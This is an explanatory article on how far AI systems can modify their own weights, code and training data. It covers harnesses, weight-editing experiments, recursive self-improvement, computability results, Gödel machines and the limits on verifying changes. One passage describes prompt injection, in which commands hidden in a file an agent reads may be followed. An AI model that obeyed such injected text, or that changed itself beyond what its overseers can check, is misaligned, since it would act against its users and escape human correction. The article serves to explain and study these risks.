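# How Far AI Systems Could Modify Their Own Weights, Code and Training Data

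## What an AI system consists of and the ways it can be changed

Self-modification, in artificial intelligence, is a lasting change to a system's weights, software or training data that the system itself chose or wrote. Most of the systems concerned are built on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The weights are the numbers inside the network that determine what it computes, and training on a large body of data first produces them. Ordinary software runs the network and connects it to tools. AI systems already help to change all three. They write training examples for themselves and revise the software around them, and in November 2026 two groups had language models write changes to their own weights with no training step (Zhang and Li, 2026, *Recursive Self-Editing*; Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*).

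### One request to an agent

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer, handles the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, receives the request and assembles a long text called the prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, last, the user's request. The harness then sends the prompt to a server.

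Software on the server turns the prompt into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or word fragment in a fixed vocabulary. It runs the network on them to get one new token, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete. In Bolin's example, the first reply contains a request to run the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the server. This continues until a reply contains no tool request, such as a message that the diagram is in place.

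The network only produces tokens, and every action on the computer goes through the harness. The request doesn't change the weights. The server treats every request as new, so the network appears to have memory only because the harness, Codex, keeps the full history and resends it each time. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

### Weights, layers and the forward pass

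A weight is a number by which a network multiplies an input. If a tiny network receives the numbers 2 and 1 and has the weights 0.5 and −1, it computes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Changing the second weight to 1 changes the result to 2 for the same input. A language model does this kind of arithmetic with very large tables of weights, called matrices.

Qwen3.8-27B, the open model that Zhang and Li edited, has 27 billion weights. According to Qwen, the Alibaba team that publishes it, the network has 64 layers, which are stages of computation that run one after another. At each layer, the network holds a list of 5,120 numbers for every token, called the hidden state. The layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens, then passes each hidden state through a feed-forward block, whose matrices expand the list to 17,408 numbers and reduce it back to 5,120. After the last layer, one more matrix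 turns the hidden state into 248,320 scores, one for each entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks one of the high-scoring tokens. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format. Separate serving programs, such as vLLM or SGLang, load the weights from files and run the model. The weights are data to these programs, but they determine what the system does much as a program's code would.

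### Training, fine-tuning and low-rank edits

Nobody types in 27 billion numbers. Developers choose data and a training recipe, meaning the objective, the settings and the training code, and a procedure by the name of gradient descent finds the weights. Take a network with a single weight of 0.5, which multiplies its input. For the input 2 it gives 1, and the right answer is 3, so the squared error is 4. The gradient is the slope of the error as the weight changes, here −8, which means that a larger weight would give a smaller error. The rule is

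new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.5 to 0.58, the output from 1 to 1.16, and the error from 4 to about 3.4. Training a language model repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once. For most of the training, the right answer is the token that comes next in a real text.

Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A developer who wants a model to call tools more reliably might collect a few thousand correct calls and train on those. The developer then freezes the weights and deploys the model. Fan and colleagues start from this arrangement, in which anything a user later tells the model goes into a prompt and affects only that task.

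Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces another complete set of files. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000.

A low-rank edit can change every number in a weight matrix while storing far fewer numbers than the matrix contains. For example, a feed-forward matrix in Qwen3.8-27B has 5,120 rows and 17,408 columns, or about 89 million numbers. The simplest low-rank edit, of rank one, stores only a column of 5,120 numbers and a row of 17,408, for a total of 22,528. Multiplying every entry of the column by every entry of the row gives a full-size table of changes to add to the matrix. An edit of rank 64 is the sum of 64 such tables. Software can apply the edit while the model runs, remove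 it, or add it permanently to the weights.

| Object in Qwen3.8-27B | How many numbers | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 27 billion | 54 GB |
| One feed-forward matrix | 89 million | 178 MB |
| Rank-64 edit to that matrix | 1.4 million | 2.9 MB |
| Rank-one edit to that matrix | 22,528 | 45 KB |
| Hidden state of one token at one layer | 5,120 | 10 KB |

### Four routes of change

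**Writing the weights directly.** A system can compute new values for some weights and put them in place, with no gradient descent. When a language model does this by reasoning about a network and writing code, researchers speak of weight-space programming. Both November papers gave their models a tool for one particular operation. It replaces a matrix W with

W − α u uᵀ W,

where u is a direction in the space of hidden states (a list of 5,120 numbers of total length one) and α is a fraction. The result weakens, by that fraction, whatever the matrix writes along u. If u points along the first coordinate and α is 0.5, the edit halves every number in the first row of W and leaves the rest untouched. The hard part is choosing u. One recipe that Zhang and Li suggested to their model averages its hidden states on problems it got wrong, subtracts the average on problems it got right, and uses the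 difference as the direction to weaken.

An AI system can change its weights by writing training examples or choosing training settings, which gradient descent then uses to update the weights. Zhang and Li give the example of SEAL, a method in which a model writes both synthetic data and the training settings, and fine-tuning with these produces new weights. The model chooses what to train on but not how any particular weight changes.

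**Building a network that updates weights as it runs.** *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) describes networks in which a small set of "fast weights" changes during use while the main weights stay frozen. In the version in *Select-TTT* (2026), the network computes two lists of numbers from each token, a key and a value, then takes one gradient step on the fast weights so that the key will retrieve the value later. The deployed network uses the same update rule as the worked example above.

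A mild form of this is already common. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) discusses the Gated DeltaNet layers of the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models under the heading of fast weights. Each of these layers keeps a matrix as a running memory and revises it with every token. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 such layers out of 64, and I estimate from the published dimensions that their memory holds roughly 38 million numbers, compared with 27 billion frozen ones. I would not count this as self-modification in the sense used here, because the memory is specific to one sequence of text and the rule that revises it was learned in ordinary training.

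*Nested Learning* (2025) describes a network that learns its own update algorithm instead of changing itself by a fixed rule.

**Rewriting the surrounding software.** A change to the harness can alter an agent's behaviour while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers added resets to the harness. With the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone and the resets were useless. People made both of those changes, but a coding agent can also edit a harness, because it is a set of text files.

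The parts of an AI system that can be changed often depend on access. Codex CLI runs on the user's machine, so the agent's commands could in principle alter it, within the limits on which folders they can write to. The model's weights are normally on a remote server that receives and returns text, so local commands can't change them. The experiments that let models edit weights required open models and specially built tools.

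### What "self" refers to

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, meaning only that the process of improvement refers back to itself. The word suggests a running mind that reaches into its own workings, but the experiments support the structural meaning.

In the sessions that Fan and colleagues ran, the model writing the edit keeps its original weights. Its edit goes into a stored copy and affects only the test runs that the model requests. Zhang and Li's set-up runs copies of the current model on eight processors. Seven copies write candidate edits and later take the tests, and the eighth is kept for inspection. Eight separate sessions each produce one edit. Ordinary software then checks that each edit is small enough, loads it onto the running copies and grades the result on a gate set of 500 problems that the model never gets to read. If the best candidate beats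 the current model, the software, which stays fixed from round to round, merges that edit into the weights, and the merged model writes the next round of edits.

Three cases are worth keeping apart, because success in one does not carry over to the others:

- *Editing oneself.* The model that writes the change and the model that receives it start with the same weights.
- *Editing another model.* Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a frontier model edited the weights of a much smaller one. The editor there can be far more capable than the network it has to understand.
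- *Building a successor.* The system helps to design and train a new model, which may have a different size and structure. The old system's weights need not change at all.

Some experiments fall between these. Fan and colleagues also overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise and had the model repair the damage. They compare this to a physician treating their own illness, but an intact model did the reasoning and repaired a damaged near-copy of itself. The experiment leaves open whether a damaged system could diagnose itself.

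Building a successor also allows much larger changes than an edit, because a new training run can produce a network with a different size or structure. An edit, as Fan and colleagues define it, replaces some matrices with others of the same shape, so a network with 27 billion weights still has 27 billion afterwards.

### Modification, improvement and recursion

When Codex adds a diagram to a README file, it changes the user's project but not itself. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for coding agents in general. They treat repairing a program as task work, however good the repair is, and consider the agent changed only if something it will reuse has changed. They also distinguish proposed updates from accepted ones, so a model that writes a new version of its harness has not modified the harness until that version goes into use.

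Self-modification can make a system worse. Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance on tasks that were not used to choose the change. Separate tasks are needed because, if eight candidates are tested on the same 500 problems and the highest scorer is selected, part of its lead is likely to be luck. Zhang and Li therefore set aside another 500 problems, which neither the model nor the selection procedure uses, and report the final model's score on those as well.

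Recursive self-improvement asks for more again: the improved system must make the next improvement, and make it better or faster. A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, supplies a convenient notation. Call the thing under improvement X, the feedback on its performance Φ, and the machinery that proposes, tests and applies changes the improver, I. One round is then

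X(next) = I(X, Φ).

If I stays the same while X gets better, the process is repeated improvement under a fixed procedure. It becomes recursive when I also changes. The two November experiments differ on this point. Fan and colleagues begin every session from the base weights, so a good edit never helps the model write the next one. In Zhang and Li's loop, the edited model writes the next edit, which changes part of I, but the tools, the grading and the rule for accepting edits stay as people wrote them. Even a string of successful rounds in that loop would not show that the model had become a better editor without comparing the later model's edits with the original's under the same conditions.

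Usage of this term varies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote in mid-2026 that it had not reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasises the feedback and allows the improver to be a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and computers, even if no single AI rewrites itself.

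In an early account of the idea, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" as each generation designed the next. The argument applies whichever part of the machine changes, and whether the machine modifies itself or designs a separate system. However, it depends on the size of the later gains. If every round yields half the gain of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain.

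## When data counts as code: the formal results

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute, gives an exact sense in which a model's weights can be both data and code. In this theory, a description is a program only relative to an interpreter, which is any fixed procedure I that takes a description p and an input x and returns an output. If I(p, x) gives the value of some function for every input x, then p is a program for I that computes that function.

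The same file can be a program for one interpreter and plain data for another. Python runs a Python script, whereas a text editor only displays it.

### Universal machines and self-reference

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a tape of symbols and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in front of it, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and enters a new state. In a 1936–37 paper, Alan Turing showed how to write the table itself as a string of symbols. One rule in his example is "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2". He encoded it as DADDCRDAA, where DA stands for state 1, D for a blank, DC for 0, R for right and DAA for state 2.

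Turing then described a universal machine, which takes the coded table of any other machine along with an input and carries out that machine's steps. The universal machine's own rules never change, so a user makes it compute something else by changing only the string on the tape.

Modern stored-program computers apply the same idea by keeping instructions and data in one memory, so a program can write another program or overwrite its own instructions. Lisp makes this especially convenient because its programs are lists, which are also its ordinary data. A Lisp program can build the list `(* (sin 1.1) (cos 2.03))`, replace `cos` with `sin`, and run the result. Programmers call languages like this homoiconic, though the term is informal and almost any language can manipulate its own programs somehow. A language model lacks this convenience because it reads and writes text, while its weights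 are matrices.

Stephen Kleene proved two further results in the 1930s that bear on self-modification. According to the s-m-n theorem, there is a mechanical way to take a program with two inputs, fix the first, and get a program with one input. For example, fixing x at 3 in a program for x + y gives a program that adds 3 to whatever it receives. Information can therefore move freely between the input and the program. If the original program is an interpreter and the fixed input is a script, the result is a standalone program that does what the script did. A programmer could also copy all of a network's weights into the source code as constants, and the network would behave exactly as before.

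Kleene's recursion theorem concerns self-reference. For any computable procedure f that takes a program's description and an input, there is a program e whose output on every input x is f(e, x). In other words, e can use its own full description. The simplest illustration is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. This is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

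The first line of the quine stores a template of the whole program with a gap in it, and the second line fills the gap with the template itself. Because the quine uses this text twice, as a pattern to follow and as material to insert, it can reproduce itself without storing a complete copy of itself.

The recursion theorem guarantees only that such programs exist, not that a given program has access to its own description. A deployed language model normally can't list its weights, which is why the November 2026 self-editing experiments needed special tools.

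A related theorem by Hartley Rogers limits automatic improvement. For any computable procedure that rewrites programs, at least one program computes the same function before and after the rewrite, so no such procedure can improve every program. This limit is weak in practice because the unimproved program may be useless anyway.

### Weights, data and prompts as programs

Let F be the forward computation of a network with a given structure, w the network's weights and x an input. The network's output is F(w, x), so the weights are a program for F.

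Let T be the training procedure, D the training data and s the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and any other random choices. Training produces the weights T(D, s), and the trained network's output is F(T(D, s), x). If T, F and s are fixed, the data is a program for the combined procedure of training a network and then running it. Training acts as a compiler, which translates a program from one language into another. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can check a compiler against the rules of the source language, but no separate rules specify which network a data set should produce.

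A prompt is also a program, this time for a network with fixed weights.

| Program | Interpreter held fixed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | The forward computation F | F(w, x) |
| Training data D | Training with seed s, then F | F(T(D, s), x) |
| Prompt p | F with weights w | F(w, p followed by x) |

A very small network shows how a number can act as a program. It has a unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 (it "fires") when x1 + x2 is greater than a threshold b, and 0 otherwise.

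| x1 | x2 | Sum | Output at b = 0.5 | Output at b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR at b = 0.5 and AND at b = 1.5. Changing this one number changes the function, even though the procedure that adds the inputs and compares the sum with b stays the same. The size of a change to b is a poor guide to its effect. Moving b from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the function as OR, while moving it from 0.99 to 1 turns OR into AND.

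This interpreter is also very limited. There are infinitely many values of b, but they give only four functions: OR, AND, always 1 and always 0. There are sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, and no value of b gives, for example, "exactly one of the inputs is 1".

Training examples can act quite literally as instructions that program a learner. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) studies learners that update after every example, in a fixed order. One is a support vector machine, a simple classifier. In the simplified version at the centre of the proof, each example consists of inputs x and a label y of +1 or −1. If y(w · x) is less than 1, the classifier adds yx to its weights w. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

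Suppose that a single weight stores one bit, with +1 for true and −1 for false. Two training examples are enough to flip it:

| | Weight starts at +1 | Weight starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| After x = 4, y = +1 | +1 (no update) | 3 |
| After x = 2, y = −1 | −1 | +1 |

The order of the examples matters, as it does for instructions in a program. If the second example comes first, the weight ends at 3 from either starting point, so the bit is lost.

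Chatziafratis and colleagues built short sequences of examples that copy a bit, erase it, or combine two bits with NAND, which gives false only when both inputs are true. NAND gates can build any logic circuit. A circuit with n inputs and m gates needs n + m + 3 weights. Each pass over the data runs the circuit once and feeds its output back in as the next input, so repeated passes over the same data can perform any computation whose memory use grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The result also holds for neural networks with one hidden layer.

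Even a simple question, such as whether the first weight ever becomes positive, is therefore PSPACE-hard. Researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no efficient general solution. But the proof depends on examples chosen and ordered for the purpose, and Chatziafratis and colleagues note that their classifier nearly converges when viewed at a coarse scale. The broad results of ordinary training may be predictable even where its exact path is not.

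**Prompts as instructions.** Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed networks whose fixed weights run programs supplied in the input. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to let each position in a sequence draw information from others. In a looped transformer, the output of one run becomes the input of the next. The input has separate parts for the commands, the memory and a scratchpad.

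Their simplest machine has only one kind of instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or less, the machine jumps to instruction c; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. This is enough for general computation. For instance, to add the number at a to the number at b, a program subtracts the number at a from a cell holding zero, then subtracts the result from the number at b.

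Nine layers are enough to run one instruction. They find the current instruction, copy the two numbers to the scratchpad, subtract, write back the result and choose the next instruction. Since the loop repeats the same layers, a longer program needs a longer input but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also built 13-layer networks that do linear algebra, and one that trains another small network by gradient descent. They chose all these weights by hand, and warn that their method has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

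Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more general result. They described a single transformer of fixed size that can compute any computable function, given a prompt for that function. The same prompt works for inputs of any length. It lists the instructions of a two-tape machine that can move left or right, write 0 or 1, jump depending on the symbol it reads, and halt. The transformer writes a record of each step as text and reads it back to work out the next. If a Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t log t steps.

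They also ruled out some ways the theorem might have been trivial. The transformer can't have memorised every function, because there are infinitely many and it is finite. The prompt can't simply list the answers, because there are also infinitely many possible inputs. And the code that translates inputs into tokens and reads out the answer runs too quickly to compute the functions itself.

The ability to take instructions from text is also a security problem. Old telephone networks sent control tones along the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls by playing the right tone. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. The security researcher Bruce Schneier, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that language models don't permit this separation, because what makes them useful is that "the data affects the code".

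When the coding agent in the earlier example edits a README file, the file's contents enter the same prompt as the user's request. If someone has hidden a command in the file, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority, which makes it less likely to follow hidden commands, but the file and the request still share a prompt. A prompt by itself leaves no lasting change, so although Schneier describes models as modifying themselves in response to their input, a prompt becomes part of self-modification only if the system stores it and uses it again.

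### The power of a fixed interpreter

Any string is a program for some interpreter. Someone could define an interpreter that sorts its input whenever its program is the word "banana". "Banana" would then be a sorting program, although the sorting method would be entirely in the interpreter. The claim that data is code is therefore informative only when the interpreter is fixed before anyone chooses the data and it is clear which functions different data can make it compute.

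This test matters for some theorems about training. According to *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020), gradient descent can reproduce the weights that any other algorithm would find, given a specially extended network with fewer than 12 extra layers. But the extended network depends on the algorithm, so much of the program is in the network's design rather than the data. The transformer of Qiu and colleagues does better on this test because it uses the same weights and encoding for every function.

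The training procedure also affects what a network can learn. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) compares stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after one or a few examples, with full gradient descent, which averages over all the data before each update. Given a suitable network, stochastic gradient descent can learn everything that efficient algorithms can learn, but full gradient descent can't.

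Theorists have worked out in some detail the limits of what a transformer can compute in a forward pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results, most of which compare transformers with logic circuits. A circuit family belongs to the class TC⁰ if its depth stays constant as the input grows, its size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and it uses AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, like the threshold unit above with b set to half the number of inputs.

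A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. To prove this, researchers replace each layer with a small circuit of constant depth and join the circuits. The proof assumes that the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of bits stays constant, the transformer can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates.

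A fixed stack of layers appears unable to work out, in one forward pass, where a ball under one of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long list of swaps. A person can do this by remembering the ball's position and updating it after every swap, but the layers keep no such running record. If TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most researchers believe but no one has proved, then no choice of weights will make one forward pass give the right answer for every list.

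The difficulty goes away if the network can write down the ball's position after each swap. It can do this in a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that a model writes and then reads back before it answers. The central result of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) is that t intermediate tokens are enough to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. The table combines this paper's results with the later ones in the survey, for inputs of length n.

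| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with finitely many states can solve, such as the cups; nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

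The proofs of what transformers *can* do rely on idealised designs. Merrill and Sabharwal use attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and they slightly generalise the usual step that rescales the hidden state. Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) closed part of this gap by proving that softmax transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can compute anything a Turing machine can, if they also receive information about the relative positions of tokens.

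Extra layers help too. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer whose depth grows with log n can tell whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another, which a fixed-depth transformer probably can't do in one pass. Widening the layers is much less effective, because at fixed depth the width would have to grow faster than any power of n to go beyond TC⁰.

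These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so a model that edits its own weights can change which function a forward pass computes, but it can't take the forward pass out of TC⁰. Changing the harness to let the model write more intermediate steps can extend what the whole system computes, even if the weights stay the same. But the theorems describe inputs that grow without bound. A real model has a maximum input length, and a large enough network might solve every case up to that length in one pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard the connection between these theorems and the behaviour of trained models as a central open problem.

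### The objection that weights contain no instructions

A weight file has no "if" statements, loops or ordered steps. For an input of a given length, the forward pass does much the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. One could therefore reasonably object that the software contains all the instructions and the weights are only settings, like the position of a volume knob.

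But instructions don't have to look like instructions. A SUBLEQ program, like a set of weights, is just a list of numbers. Turing's universal machine follows the same rules whichever program it runs, and a string on its tape counts as an instruction because of what the machine does in response. A volume knob also fits the definition of a program, but its interpreter has an extremely small range of functions. The important difference between a knob and a set of weights is how many functions each can select.

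Networks can also branch. The threshold unit gives different outputs on either side of b, and other units can use its output to let a signal through or block it. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) puts a whole program into the weights in this way, with one group of attention heads for each line. All the groups fetch their data at the same time, and a gate then passes on only the data for the line that should run next. The network therefore does the work for every line and discards most of it, whereas an ordinary processor would skip the other lines.

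Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculated weights for exact arithmetic and added them to two trained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, with no gradient descent and no training examples. The main difficulty was that these models rescale the hidden state at every layer, by a factor that isn't known in advance and can vary more than 250-fold. Sah solved this by carrying a reference number alongside each value. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so the ratio that the added weights compute stays the same.

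On 1,200 six-digit problems, the modified Granite model got 99.17% right and the modified Qwen model got 100%. When Sah instead fine-tuned the same models with LoRA on 12,800 examples, they got 42.2% and 61.7%. The new circuits have at most 0.057% as many non-zero weights as the models. Other developers have gone further. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists processors and a file system compiled into small Qwen models.

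The reply refutes the claim that weights *can't* contain a program with instructions and branches. It leaves open whether ordinary training produces weights with parts that anyone could identify as instructions. Sah avoided this problem by widening the hidden state and putting the circuit in the new positions, where it interferes little with what training produced. Researchers have recovered readable Python code from some small trained networks, as a later section describes, but weights can meet the definition of a program even if no one can recover readable code from them.

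### From equivalence to useful change

If weights are a program, then for any function the network can compute, some edit to the weights will produce it. But that doesn't provide a way to find the edit. A model with 27 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 432 billion possible settings, and the formal results don't indicate which of them are improvements. Nearly all the theorems about what transformers can compute prove that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but don't show whether gradient descent or a model editing itself would find them.

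Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a particularly exact version of the equivalence. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considers looped transformers whose weights come from a fixed, finite set of values, and measures the total size of the weights in units of the smallest non-zero value. As K grows, the smallest total that suffices to compute the function approaches

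K / log₂ K.

If the formula held exactly, the smallest network for a function whose shortest program is one million bits long would have a total weight of about 50,000 units.

In the proof, Musat turns a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights and their positions, and the positions account for the logarithm. He turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the choice of which weights are non-zero. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as K grows.

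So there is a known conversion rate between code and weights, at least for the smallest network that does a given job. However, no algorithm can compute K for every function, so no general method can find these smallest networks and confirm that they are the smallest. Musat's result concerns the best possible outcome of training, and real training may stop far short of it.

Understanding an edit is a separate problem from finding one. In the two-input unit, a person can check all four cases after changing b. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check this way. The next section covers the general limits on verifying programs by other means. Chatziafratis and colleagues identify a further difficulty specific to training data. Even someone who knows every example, their order and the update rule may have no quick way to predict a particular weight.

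The most practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Two programs can compute the same function while one does vastly more work than the other. A model with 27 billion weights does roughly 54 billion multiplications and additions for each token. If it simulates an ordinary program by writing one token per step, it does all of that arithmetic for a step that a processor completes in one or a few operations. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise say that running a large transformer for as many forward passes as their theorem allows would probably take too much computation to be practical.

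*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) shows the gap on a small scale. Leading language models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network to play it, without training it. They appear to have designed a strategy from explicit rules and then translated it into weights. One network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, many of them large enough to make its units act as on/off switches. The models also wrote ordinary programs for the same task, and every model's programs scored higher than its networks.

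## What theory says a self-modifying system can guarantee

A system that can write changes to itself also needs a rule for accepting them. The strictest rule is to accept a change only if there is a proof that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that follows this rule.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem-solver, such as a program that learns from rewards, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, or statements it takes as given. These describe how the hardware changes state, the program's initial code, how the environment may respond, and the resources computation uses. They also define the utility to maximise, typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The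 program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, as one would expect from the recursion theorem.

The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's current code.
2. A checking routine looks at the last line of each proof. It needs a theorem of the form

   utility of switching to the candidate now > utility of keeping the current code and searching on.

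3. If the theorem is there, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. Otherwise the old code carries on.

Some rewrites are easy to prove useful. Suppose the initial problem-solver begins with a very long set-up phase, and the axioms imply that pressing a lever always earns a reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should skip the set-up and press the lever.

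By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, whenever the machine switches to a rewrite, switching has higher expected utility than waiting for a better one. This follows because "searching on", the option on the right-hand side of the inequality, includes every rewrite the old code might find later. The utility also covers the machine's whole remaining life, so the proof accounts for any further rewrites the new code will make.

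The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. For the machine to do well in practice, the axioms must also be true. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment incorrectly, and the machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

No practical system runs this way. Nobody has axioms that describe a company's codebase or its users in enough detail to prove that a rewrite will help. The search is also very slow, because it gives longer proof-writing programs exponentially less time. With 10 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. At a billion steps a second, the searcher would take roughly 3,000 years to run one step of that program. Schmidhuber proves that the search has the best possible order of growth as problems get harder, but this kind of result ignores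 constant factors, including the factor of 10²⁰ here.

Some good rewrites also can't be proven to be improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If one of those statements is that a rewrite would be an improvement, the machine has to skip that rewrite.

### The cost of checking a change in advance

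A more modest requirement would be proof only that a change is safe, for example that the new program will never issue a certain forbidden command. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide even this correctly for every program. The theorem applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

The proof turns a safety checker into a solution to the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x and issues the forbidden command if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever on x. A checker that was always right about safety could therefore tell which programs halt, so no such checker can exist.

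Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs, so a system could accept only changes written in a form it can verify. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem depends on infinite domains, whereas a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its limited lifetime.

For a fixed finite network with a maximum input length, the question is decidable, because a checker could in principle try every input. But Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, which allows about 10⁵³⁹⁵ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens.

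Cleverer methods use the network's structure. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a checker assumes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether any input with that on-off pattern breaks a given rule. But the number of patterns can double with every added unit. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Their solver avoids examining most of the patterns, but some checks still took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. By comparison, Qwen3.8-27B has about 1.1 million feed-forward units for each token.

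A verifier also needs a precise rule to check. "Never advise a left turn when the other aircraft is close on the left" can be written as inequalities about inputs and outputs, but nobody has a comparable formula for "gives honest advice".

### The Löbian obstacle

A system can't check every action of its successor in advance if the successor is meant to solve problems that the original can't, so it needs a general argument for trusting the successor's reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

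Suppose that system A wants to build B, which will reason from the same axioms, T, and take an action only after proving it safe. A might argue like this:

1. B will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore B's actions will be safe.

A can't prove step 2. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". For example, if S is "0 = 1", proving "if T proves S, then S is true" would mean proving that T never proves 0 = 1, and so that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

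A can still approve a successor, B, that reasons from weaker axioms. For example, A's axioms might consist of B's axioms plus the statement that whatever B's axioms prove is true. But B can then only approve a successor whose axioms are weaker still. A designer could start with enough extra axioms for a hundred generations, but each generation would have one fewer than the last.

The main reply is that a system doesn't need certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to reasoning with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016), for example, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The procedure defers to its later probabilities before it has computed them. Given that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it now assigns that statement a probability of roughly 95%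 or higher.

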